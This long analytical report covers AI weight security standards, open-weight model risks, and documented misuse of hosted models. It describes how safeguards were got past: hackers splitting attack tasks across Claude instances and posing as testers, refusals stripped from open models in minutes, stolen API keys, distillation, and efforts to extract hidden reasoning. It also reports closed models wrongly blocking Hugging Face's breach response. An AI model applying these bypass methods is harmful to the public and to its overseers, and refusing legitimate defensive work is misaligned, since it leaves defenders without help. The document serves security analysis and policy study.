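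The developer would sort staff into five levels by access, with stricter checks at each higher level. Only people at the top level could enter the secure areas without an escort, and at least two authorised people would always have to be present. The developer would repeat background checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. People with the most access would also accept close monitoring of their work and restrictions on what they could do after leaving the company.

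The developer would similarly scrutinize its suppliers, testing samples of AI chips before accepting them and inspecting critical hardware, for example with X-rays. It would also quarantine and screen outside data before using it, because an attacker could plant material there to sabotage a model during training. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* acknowledges that even the best available screening can't reliably catch such material.

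Several other problems remain unsolved. The task force has not set specific limits on outgoing data, since these depend on the model's size and on who might attack. It is unsure whether suitable chips will be ready in time, because manufacturers must design security features into them years before they go on sale. It also doubts that a private company can vet staff well enough to find foreign spies. The company can't search government intelligence files, and privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may restrict how closely it can monitor employees.

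This last problem is one reason many people working on SL5 want the government involved. *AI Security Priorities* argues that only a government can provide the counterintelligence and secure sites that SL5 needs. It also argues that companies have too little incentive to pay for them, because each extra layer of protection costs more while most of the benefit goes to society. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach that level.

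### The cost to research

Strict security slows researchers down because some of its limits affect legitimate work as well as theft. If a limit on data transfer means that stealing a terabyte would take a year, sending a terabyte to another data centre would take just as long. This is a serious problem for companies that train one model across several sites, since the sites have to exchange large amounts of data. The task force suggests that they could perhaps exchange it once a day on storage devices, but accepts that this kind of training may not be feasible at SL5.

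Researchers also often change a program, run it and immediately change it again. The standard bans this inside the enclaves. If approving each version took a day, someone who used to test ten versions in an afternoon would need two working weeks. The delay would mostly affect people who study or alter the weights directly, because others could keep experimenting outside the enclaves.

Thiergart warned in 2025 that the extreme separation of information common in US government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. Researchers who know only their own part of a project can't easily help with someone else's or notice that two teams are solving the same problem. She also said that government security clearances take too long and that many of the companies' technical staff are not US citizens. Allowing only cleared citizens to work on the best models would exclude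 many of the people who build them.

Putting everyone near a remote data centre would make isolation simpler, but Thiergart thinks few leading engineers would agree to move to the desert. The standard instead allows secure offices in places such as San Francisco, with encrypted connections to the data centre. Engineers there would have to work in a shielded room without their phones.

Nobody seems to have published data on how much all this would slow research. *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, MATS's description of a research placement, lists a trial of an isolated network and tests of researchers' productivity among the possible projects. MATS says the task force is also building mock SL5 data centres with leading AI companies. Until results are available, claims that SL5 would cripple research or barely slow it are mostly guesses.

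Cutting off customers' access may be easier to accept. The task force expects that once AI can do most AI research, a company will gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. The company could then keep that model in an enclave and sell a weaker one. This would not help a developer whose most dangerous model is also its main product.

### What company policies and laws require

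None of the current rules for developers described here requires anything close to SL5.

| | What it requires for weights | Who decides how strong the protection is? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' safety policies | Some form of weight security, in 11 of the 12 policies METR compared | The company, which can usually change the policy |
| EU Code of Practice | Security against model theft, with an exemption for some weaker models | The company, within commitments it makes by signing |
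| California's Senate Bill 53 | A public framework that covers how the developer secures unreleased weights | The company, which then has to follow its framework |

California's law, as METR quotes it, requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes. A company that promised SL4 and delivered SL2 could therefore be breaking the law, while one that promised only SL2 could comply with much less effort. This could discourage ambitious promises, but customers and officials can at least compare the promises that companies publish.

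METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates what following the EU code could involve. METR based it mainly on the code and wrote it for an imaginary developer, which encrypts unreleased weights, limits unmonitored access by staff and takes measures against insiders. These duties don't apply to a model less capable than one anyone can already download. The exemption is sensible, because a thief would gain little from stealing a model worse than a free one. But it could be hard to apply to a model that is weaker overall and stronger in one dangerous subject.

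METR also shows how a developer might tie a level of security to a test result. In its example, the developer has to reach SL3 before it develops a model that succeeds half the time on hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. METR chose this threshold as an illustration, and the EU code doesn't prescribe it. METR also warns that the protections in its example may not be sufficient.

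Someone also has to check that companies follow such rules. RAND has studied how the US enforces security standards in the nuclear, chemical and health-care sectors as possible models for AI. Even under SL5, the task force's draft lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings. The task force lists as an open question whether this would provide meaningful assurance.

### Could any developer keep out a state?

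Some of RAND's experts doubted that any system could seriously hinder a state's highest-priority operation. The state needs to find only one route the defenders overlooked. It can also recruit, deceive or threaten staff, and no security standard can list every method spies use. On this view, the only safe approach is not to create a model that such a state would want so badly.

Companies may also refuse to adopt the most disruptive measures, such as full isolation and strict control over suppliers, even if those measures would work. They might then choose weaker substitutes and still call the result SL5. Letting companies certify their own buildings would make this easier.

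Better engineering can address part of this. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities designed from the start to run trained models at SL5. The design divides the system into separate parts, uses data diodes (devices that let data pass in only one direction), and uses mathematical proofs to check the rules by which the parts communicate. This begins to answer Thiergart's 2025 question of whether a company could run models for users at SL5 at all. But it is still a design, and proofs about communication rules can't rule out a bribed employee or a flaw in something they don't cover.

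The stronger reply is that protection can be worth having even if it sometimes fails. Thiergart says that developers can at least make theft take far more resources. Even the most capable states can run only a handful of top-priority operations a year. If stealing a model takes one of them, a state has to give up another important target or leave the model alone. In the earlier invented example, cutting the state's chance of getting the weights from 40% to 20% would reduce its expected harm from $116 million to $88 million a year. Delaying theft also helps if defenders use the time to fix weaknesses the model could exploit.

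The sceptics are probably right that no developer can guarantee that its weights are safe from every state, which is a good reason not to rely on weight security alone for a model whose theft would be catastrophic. It is a much weaker reason to stay at SL3, because better protection would still stop many of the ordinary state operations that are far more common.

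## What does an attacker gain by holding the weights?

No developer can be certain of keeping its weights from a state, so it matters what a thief could do with them. No theft of a leading model has been publicly confirmed, but some developers publish their weights, and anyone who downloads these can do nearly everything a thief could do with stolen ones. Experience with these open-weight models suggests that a thief could remove the safeguards quickly. Running one of the largest models is harder, because it takes more hardware than most individuals own.

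### What happens to the safeguards

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on protecting open-weight models. A developer can publish filters for requests and answers alongside the weights, but anyone who runs the model can easily switch them off. A thief might not have to do that, because stealing a hosted model's weights mostly leaves its classifiers behind.

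The developer also cannot withdraw a copy of the weights. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month.

Refusal training comes with the weights, so a thief has to remove it. The Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, using free software and no specialist hardware, in an investigation that also appeared in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The altered model answered questions that the original had refused. The Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, also tested an altered version of Google's Gemma 3, which answered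 a question about a chemical attack and wrote code for stealing credit card details.

The software's creator told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which others had downloaded 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own figures, and far fewer than 13 million people may have downloaded the models. But altered models are easy to find. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported in October 2026 that Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, listed more than 8,000 under the usual label for them. Google told the Financial Times that all open models face this problem and that it tests its own carefully before launch.

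The Financial Times test measured whether the models answered, but not whether the answers were correct or would have helped an attacker. However, Microsoft and Nvidia warn in a paper that altering a model can weaken its protections without reducing its performance, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*.

Someone who steals a model's weights has an advantage over a jailbreaker on long tasks, because a hosted model's safeguards may block any of the steps. Once the thief has removed the refusals from the private copy, these safeguards no longer apply, and the thief can repeat a failed attempt as often as the hardware allows without losing an account.

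Some open-weight models offer little resistance even before anyone alters them. The safeguards on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not block any of the offensive hacking in government tests, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused cybersecurity tasks, but testers at the UK AI Security Institute got past the refusals by asking again a few times (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

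### What a thief still needs

To run at a useful speed, a model has to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. A rough estimate of the memory is:

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter × 1.2

The last factor adds 20% for working data, such as the conversation so far. Long conversations or many simultaneous users would need more. The next table assumes chips with 80 gigabytes of memory, like Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip. The last row is for a model the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to *Kimi K3’s Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026).

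| Model | Size of the weights | Memory needed | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trillion parameters at two bytes each | 2,000 GB | 2,400 GB | 30 |
| One trillion at one byte | 1,000 GB | 1,200 GB | 15 |
| One trillion at half a byte | 500 GB | 600 GB | 8 |
| 2.8 trillion at half a byte | 1,400 GB | 1,680 GB | 21 |

These chips usually come in servers of eight, so a thief would need two servers to run the trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, the model would fit on one server, though its answers might get somewhat worse. A top gaming card has about 32 gigabytes of memory, so even the compressed model would need 19 of them.

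If a chip costs, in round figures, $30,000 to buy or $3 an hour to rent, two servers would cost $480,000 to buy or about $35,000 a month to rent. One server would cost half as much. These costs are beyond most individuals but within the $1 million budget that RAND assumes for an operation by a crime syndicate. Renting is cheaper for a short project, but the rental company would have a record of it and might notice something suspicious.

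Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. For example, one version of Alibaba's Qwen3, listed in data from the research organisation Epoch AI, has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion at a time. This reduces the calculation needed but not the size of the weights. A patient thief could keep most of the weights in cheaper, slower memory and wait longer for each answer. The delay might be acceptable for someone who needs a few dozen answers about a weapon, but not for someone running hundreds of hacking agents.

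A thief needs far less hardware than the developer, which has to run many copies of the model to serve millions of customers. One copy may be enough for a criminal group.

The thief also needs software that can run the model. Developers of open-weight models usually publish enough detail for others to write this software. The designs of leading hosted models are mostly secret, so a thief who took only the weights might have to work out how the model's parts fit together. An insider may already know this. To use the model for hacking, the thief would also need tools that let it run commands and keep track of its progress over a long attack.

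Finally, a stolen copy doesn't receive updates. The developer can keep improving its own version, and the thief would have to steal the newer model to get those improvements.

States with strong technical agencies could meet all of these requirements. A well-funded criminal group probably could too, if it had or hired people who know how to run large models. An insider may have the skill but not the hardware, and might find it easier to sell the weights than to use them. Most novices couldn't run a trillion-parameter model themselves even if someone posted it online, but a criminal group could run it and sell them access. Novices could more easily run smaller models, which need much less hardware.

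### Can a developer make the weights safer in advance?

Some researchers try to keep dangerous abilities out of the weights, or make them hard to restore, because a thief can disable almost any other safeguard. The most promising approach is to filter the training data so that the model never learns the dangerous material. O'Brien, who co-wrote the 2026 survey, helped develop a multi-stage filter that takes less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. Casper and colleagues report that such filtering can greatly reduce what a model knows about biological threats, and that some filtered models resist thousands of steps of fine-tuning, each a small adjustment of the weights. But the filter also removed many harmless documents.

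Filtering training data doesn't always work. OpenAI used it for its gpt-oss models, but OpenAI researchers who tested a version of it on those models found it ineffective. It is hard to say why, because developers often don't disclose how much data they removed. Filtering seems to work better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics or general behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. Researchers don't yet know whether it can remove hacking ability without also removing the ability to defend systems.

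A filtered model can also look up information missing from its training data. O'Brien and his co-authors found that a model with little knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. Human experts search more effectively than novices, so a model trained without the subject might also search for it poorly, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

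Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that a model without knowledge of dangerous subjects may fail to detect that someone is using it for malicious purposes. The concern is reasonable for a hosted model, where detecting the purpose can lead to a refusal. It matters much less for stolen weights, because the thief would remove the refusals anyway.

Developers can also try tamper-resistant training, which is meant to make later changes to the model ineffective. In one design, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the model to withstand it. Other designs add noise to the model's internal calculations on dangerous subjects or teach it false information about dangerous procedures.

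Attempts to make safeguards survive fine-tuning have had weak results so far. Attackers can undo ordinary refusal training and unlearning within dozens of steps of fine-tuning. Researchers who propose tamper-resistant methods often report that the methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but when other teams attack them, the best last only several hundred steps. Methods that last longer usually make the model noticeably worse at other things.

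Even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so Casper and colleagues doubt that tamper resistance can yet be a meaningful barrier. Fine-tuning a trillion-parameter model would cost more, because it takes more memory than running one. But even a cost 1,000 times higher would be only tens of thousands of dollars, which a criminal group could afford. Getting suitable training data could be a bigger obstacle, though nobody has established how much it would slow an attacker.

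A developer could also try to make a copy useless on other machines. Hardware locking ties a model to particular secure chips, but it requires specialised equipment and isn't yet practical for most developers. Another method keeps the model encrypted even while it runs, so that only the developer can prepare requests for it. Current versions handle models with tens of millions of parameters, and a trillion-parameter model is more than 10,000 times larger.

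Filtering is therefore the most useful of these defences against theft, but it creates a problem for developers who want to sell the dangerous ability to trusted customers. Anthropic serves Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from the same weights. A developer could instead train a filtered model for the public and a complete one for a few approved users. It would then have to guard the dangerous weights in fewer places, but would pay for much of the training twice.

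### How far behind are open-weight models?

An attacker has no reason to steal or jailbreak a model if a free one is just as useful. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into an index of general capability. In May 2026, it estimated that the best open-weight models released since January were on average four months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The average gap on the index was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

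For example, Kimi K2.6 scored about 152 when Moonshot released it in April 2026. Google's closed model Gemini 3 Pro had scored slightly higher five months earlier. But GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the same week as Kimi K2.6, scored 158.

These scores are uncertain enough that Epoch's ranges for Kimi K2.6 (148 to 159) and GPT-5.5 (155 to 166) overlap. The delay also depends on the task. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Epoch AI earlier estimated the general delay at three months, so there is no clear sign that the gap on its index is closing.

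The delay on dangerous tasks matters more here than the delay on general ones. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months for models it had tested in 2025. It tested models on 70 short tasks, ranging from what a technically trained person without security experience could do to expert work, and on simulated company networks that a model had to attack without human help. Attacking one of these networks, The Last Ones, required 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

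GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched a four-month-old closed model on the short tasks and one almost seven months old on the simulated networks. The headline range of four to seven months comes from this model alone. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier, and that model was not the best available at the time. UK AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests. The networks also had no defenders trying to stop the attack.

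At the developers' advertised prices, one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open. An attacker who can accept a weaker model can therefore afford many more attempts.

Other tests suggest that open models may be further behind than these estimates imply. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on CAISI's own programming problems, which were not in any model's training data. GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Claude Opus 4.6, although it had matched that model on UK AISI's short tasks. Some of the apparent progress of open models may come from training on similar test questions.

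A short delay can also hide a large difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared models on a different index. GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. The 3.4 months are the time GLM-5.2 took to reach an older model's level, so they don't show how long open models will take to reach Fable 5's.

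This is especially important in cybersecurity, where two closed models made unusually large advances in April 2026. UK AISI warns that its estimate can't predict whether open models will repeat them. The first evidence came from Kimi K3, which Moonshot released to customers on 16 July and planned to publish as an open-weight model later that month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly less capable than the newest closed models. On a simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading US models reached step 28.5, according to TechInformed, a technology news site. The later steps are harder, so the gap in capability between Kimi K3 and the US models is larger than the gap in steps. But the assessment concluded that Kimi K3 could already attack small, poorly defended company networks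 autonomously if someone directed it and gave it initial access.

### Do attackers still need to jailbreak or steal?

A jailbreak or theft adds almost nothing to an attacker's chance of success (*S* in the earlier formula) when an open-weight model can already do the task well. For example, a criminal who wants help attacking a small, poorly defended network could use Kimi K3 or pay someone who runs it. Blocking the same request on a hosted model may then have little effect on the total harm.

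Attackers still have a reason to jailbreak a model or steal its weights to get the most advanced abilities, but the advantage may not last. Suppose a hosted model gains a new hacking ability in January and an open model matches it in July. Someone who jailbreaks the hosted model in February can use that ability five months before attackers who rely on open models. A thief who starts in January and needs 231 days to copy one terabyte, as in the earlier example, would finish in August, after the free alternative appeared. Slowing a theft can therefore remove much of its value even if the thief eventually succeeds.

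The same months give defenders time to prepare. UK AISI describes them as a window in which people with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. This works only if defenders use the time, and only for weaknesses they can repair in a few months.

The delay can change, and misuse of hosted models may be one reason it is short. In a July 2026 post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that large-scale distillation lets Chinese developers get within a few months of the best US models with fewer chips. If he is right, stopping distillation would also delay the release of dangerous abilities in open-weight models. Anthropic competes with these developers, so it has both a commercial and a security interest in the claim.

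### The dispute over publishing weights

Amodei was responding to an industry letter defending open weights. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the strong performance of Kimi K3 had prompted the letter, and the US government was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies accused of distillation. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed the letter, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI.

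The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that altered versions are hard to trace. But its signatories oppose prohibition. They argue that open models lower costs, increase competition and let customers keep control of their data. They also make three arguments about security:

- Attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability.
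- When anyone can examine a model, more people can find its weaknesses and develop safeguards.
- Closed models aren't automatically safe, because someone can break into them or misuse them, and relying on a few companies creates single points of failure.

There is good evidence for the first argument. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate using leading closed models. CBS News reported that the models' safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead. Filters on hosted models can hinder defenders while they are responding to a breach, whereas an attacker with an open-weight model doesn't face those filters.

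Amodei agrees with much of the letter and says that Anthropic has never supported banning open-weight models. He argues that banning US businesses from using them would not stop attackers, since few attackers are legitimate US businesses. But he disagrees that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, whereas developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case.

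Both arguments can be right about different dangers. The signatories' case is much stronger for cybersecurity than for biological weapons. A company that finds a software weakness can sometimes repair it in days, so giving defenders the same tools as attackers may work well, but nobody can protect a whole population from a new virus that quickly. Even in cybersecurity, publishing the weights gives attackers and defenders access at the same time, so defenders don't get a head start.

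Others would base the decision on each model's risks. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes releasing models in tiers, with open weights only when there is credible evidence that the developer can keep the risks low. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible, but warns that restrictions could favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers. It also wants rules to focus on capability and risk rather than openness alone.

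Amodei instead proposes mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. A useful test of an open model would have to include attempts to remove its safeguards. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported such a test before releasing it. A developer whose hosted model fails can add classifiers or limit who uses it. If an open model fails, keeping the weights private may be the only reliable remedy, so mandatory testing could prevent the release of particular models without a general ban.

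Testing would also have to cover developers outside the United States, since an attacker can download a model from anywhere. Amodei thinks limited cooperation with China may be possible because biological weapons made with AI would put China at risk too.

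## Which routes have malicious actors used so far?

Nearly all publicly known misuse of leading AI models has gone through hosted services. Attackers have tricked models into doing forbidden work, hidden which country they were in, used other people's accounts, and copied models by collecting their answers. Outsiders have also leaked weights that two developers had shared with them. But no theft of weights from inside a leading developer has become public.

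### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed hackers using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into organisations' computers. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

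Claude's refusal training should have prevented this. The hackers got around it by claiming to work for cybersecurity firms that were testing their clients' defences. Their software also divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate individually, and gave them to separate copies of Claude so that no copy received enough information to reveal the attack's malicious purpose.

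The hackers therefore bypassed a safeguard. Anthropic's monitoring eventually caught them because the activity went on for so long, but by then they had launched the campaign. Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the campaign's extent and banned accounts as it found them.

The hackers used a publicly available model and relied mostly on free hacking tools that security testers also use. Claude mainly saved them labour, doing 80–90% of the tactical work by Anthropic's estimate. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a weakness and exploit it, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a discovery, which slowed the hackers down because they had to check its results.

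Anthropic attributes the campaign to China without qualification, but its report contains no technical evidence that would let outsiders check this. It later gave more detail about a Russian espionage campaign that also used Claude, listing the group's malware and saying its findings matched public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian hacking group.

### Biology research in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes the Russian campaign and five cases in which scientists used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. The report covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026.

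| Research | How the user reached Claude | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| A grant application to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | A platform that hid its users' location and the content of their requests | Blocked the requests |
| Experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Servers in the US that hid the user's location | Allowed the work on two older or smaller models, but block it on stronger ones |
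| A grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade immunity | A reseller with more than a dozen customers | Did not trigger |
| A collection of venom molecules and software to optimise them | An account that evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions | Mostly did not trigger |
| The redesign of several toxins for a national research programme | An account that evaded the same restrictions | Mostly did not trigger |

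Few of these are jailbreaks in the ordinary sense. The scientists mainly evaded Anthropic's ban on users in certain countries. In the last two cases, the classifier worked as designed. Anthropic built it to stop novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, not to stop experts from studying new molecules that could become medicines or poisons.

Users got very different amounts of help. In the bird flu case, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 over several weeks. Anthropic judges that these models gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. In the orthopoxvirus case, the much stronger Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and experimental design. The proposed experiments would weaken the virus, which is probably why the request looked acceptable,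 but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen the trait they target.

In the chikungunya case, the virus research continued even after a classifier succeeded in blocking it. The block prompted an investigation, and Anthropic banned the accounts involved in May 2026, but the platform's operator returned within days. The developers had also built a fallback that used another company's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developers described it as a way to deal with excessive refusals. Claude later helped to edit papers that described the changes to the virus as a loss of function rather than a gain of function.

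It isn't clear that these users were malicious. Anthropic describes them as working scientists and doesn't claim that they intended harm. Volz reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company couldn't tell whether the research was legitimate. Anthropic links several of the projects to states or military institutions, but outsiders can't check those links because it withholds the names of the countries and laboratories. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

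The evidence of intent and evasion is clearer in a case involving conventional weapons. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, hiding the software's purpose and spreading the work over many sessions. Anthropic says its safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude.

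### Leaked and stolen weights

The two best-known leaks of restricted weights came from people outside the developer. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous internet forum. Meta had sent copies to many people, and nobody has publicly identified the leaker.

In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called "Miqu" to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed it was a compressed version of one of his company's older models. He said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it, so the source of this leak is much more certain than that of the LLaMA leak.

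In both cases, someone leaked a copy that the developer had willingly shared, so nobody had to break into the developer's systems. The leaks are good evidence that sharing weights with outsiders, one of the five settings RAND considered, is risky, but they provide little evidence of whether a hacker could steal weights from a well-guarded data centre. Neither model could do much that developers would now restrict as dangerous.

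As of December 2026, no theft of weights from a leading developer's own systems appears to have been publicly confirmed, or specifically and credibly alleged. There have been thefts of trade secrets, which are easy to confuse with thefts of weights. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, copied more than 1,000 confidential files about the company's AI chips and the software that runs its data centres. US prosecutors charged him in 2024, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. In 2023, a hacker got into an internal OpenAI discussion forum and read about the design of the company's technology, but reportedly didn't reach the systems that held its models. Neither theft is known to have given anyone a finished model to run.

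Thieves and victims both tend to keep quiet about stolen weights, so the lack of reports should change an estimate of theft only slightly. To use invented numbers, suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a state has stolen a leading model's weights, and a 20% chance that such a theft would become public. Hearing of no theft should lower the first estimate only to about 26%. The public record may omit every thief who wanted to keep the weights private, though it probably includes almost everyone who wanted to share them, such as the LLaMA and Miqu leakers.

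Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, a Greek article based on Financial Times reporting, cites two people familiar with the matter who put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, which supports the earlier estimates for leading developers. Anthropic acknowledged that it needs to invest more against advanced state attackers, while OpenAI said it has many layers of protection. These weaknesses don't show that weights have been stolen, but they make the lack of publicly reported thefts less reassuring.

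### Stolen keys and exposed servers

Some attackers don't need their own account. Software usually connects to a hosted model with an API key, a secret code that identifies the customer, and anyone who steals the key can use the model at the customer's expense. Other attackers look for servers that a company has connected to the internet without a password. Security researchers call both methods "LLMjacking".

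*The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) describes several such thefts that Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant investigated in 2026. The victims included financial, retail, technology and transport companies on three continents. Some victims' bills reached $1 million before the attackers lost access, according to *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Help Net Security, 2026).

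Some of these thieves supply a black market. A service called Jet Night charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it claims are the most advanced models, while comparable legitimate subscriptions cost $100 to $250. One of its suppliers used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, costing the victim nearly $1 million. Jet Night would need more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to pay a $1 million bill itself, which helps explain why Google's researchers think it can profit only with stolen keys.

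Criminals have also used stolen keys for further attacks. Hackers who Anthropic suspects belong to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took AI keys from several companies they broke into. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

Symantec, a security company, set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. In the summer of 2026, it received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses (Poireault, 2026, *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*). Most of the requests came from people or programs looking for models, trying stolen keys or searching for exposed settings, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*. The total therefore does not measure how many attacks succeeded.

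The most revealing request contained the complete instructions for an AI agent. The agent's operators had mistaken the decoy for a working model and expected it to run the agent. The instructions described about 74 tools and told the model to find new targets, steal passwords and databases, and install software that generates cryptocurrency for the operators. The agent could take up to 100,000 steps without asking a human. The decoy recorded the instructions but did not carry them out. Symantec doesn't name the operators, and TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* points out that the company also doesn't say how many attackers were involved or how many real victims the agent compromised.

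The instructions also included a jailbreak. When attackers steal access to a commercial model, someone else pays and risks having their account banned, but the model may still refuse requests, so attackers often need to jailbreak it too. Open-weight models on exposed servers may already have had their safeguards removed, and no developer monitors their use. Sysdig (2026), another security company, cites a count of about 175,000 exposed servers that use Ollama, a popular program for running models. In June 2026, Sysdig observed an attacker using such a server to direct an automated hacking tool.

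Victims often discover LLMjacking from an unexpected bill or a spike in use. This makes the known cases unrepresentative, because someone who wanted 50 answers about a weapon would add only a few dollars to a large company's bill. One group that Google studied deliberately tested stolen keys with requests too small to set off the victims' alerts.

### Copying a model through its answers

Companies have also used hosted models on a large scale to train their own, a practice called distillation. Allegations of this date back to 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to the Chinese developer DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distillation. It counted more than 16 million exchanges from over 24,000 accounts, Toner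 (2026) told a US Senate committee.

The figures that Anthropic published in September are much larger. It names seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges counted | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
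| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Each daily average is the total divided by the number of days, assuming for Alibaba and Moonshot that the activity lasted all three months. The totals aren't directly comparable because they cover different periods. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but Anthropic counted it over only two weeks. The five totals add up to about 190 million, roughly 12 times the February figure, though some of that increase may come from better detection rather than more distillation.

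The companies mostly reached Claude through resellers that create accounts with false identities and stolen cards or keys. When Anthropic banned a group of almost 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding their own customers' requests to Claude and saving the answers for training. SenseTime used Claude directly but also bought other users' recorded conversations from data vendors, which it could keep doing even if its own accounts were banned.

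Distillation sometimes involves jailbreaking too. The most valuable training material is a model's written reasoning, which Anthropic partly hides. One company tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, to get Claude to reveal its hidden reasoning. Most failed, but the company then ran a larger campaign using the ones that had worked.

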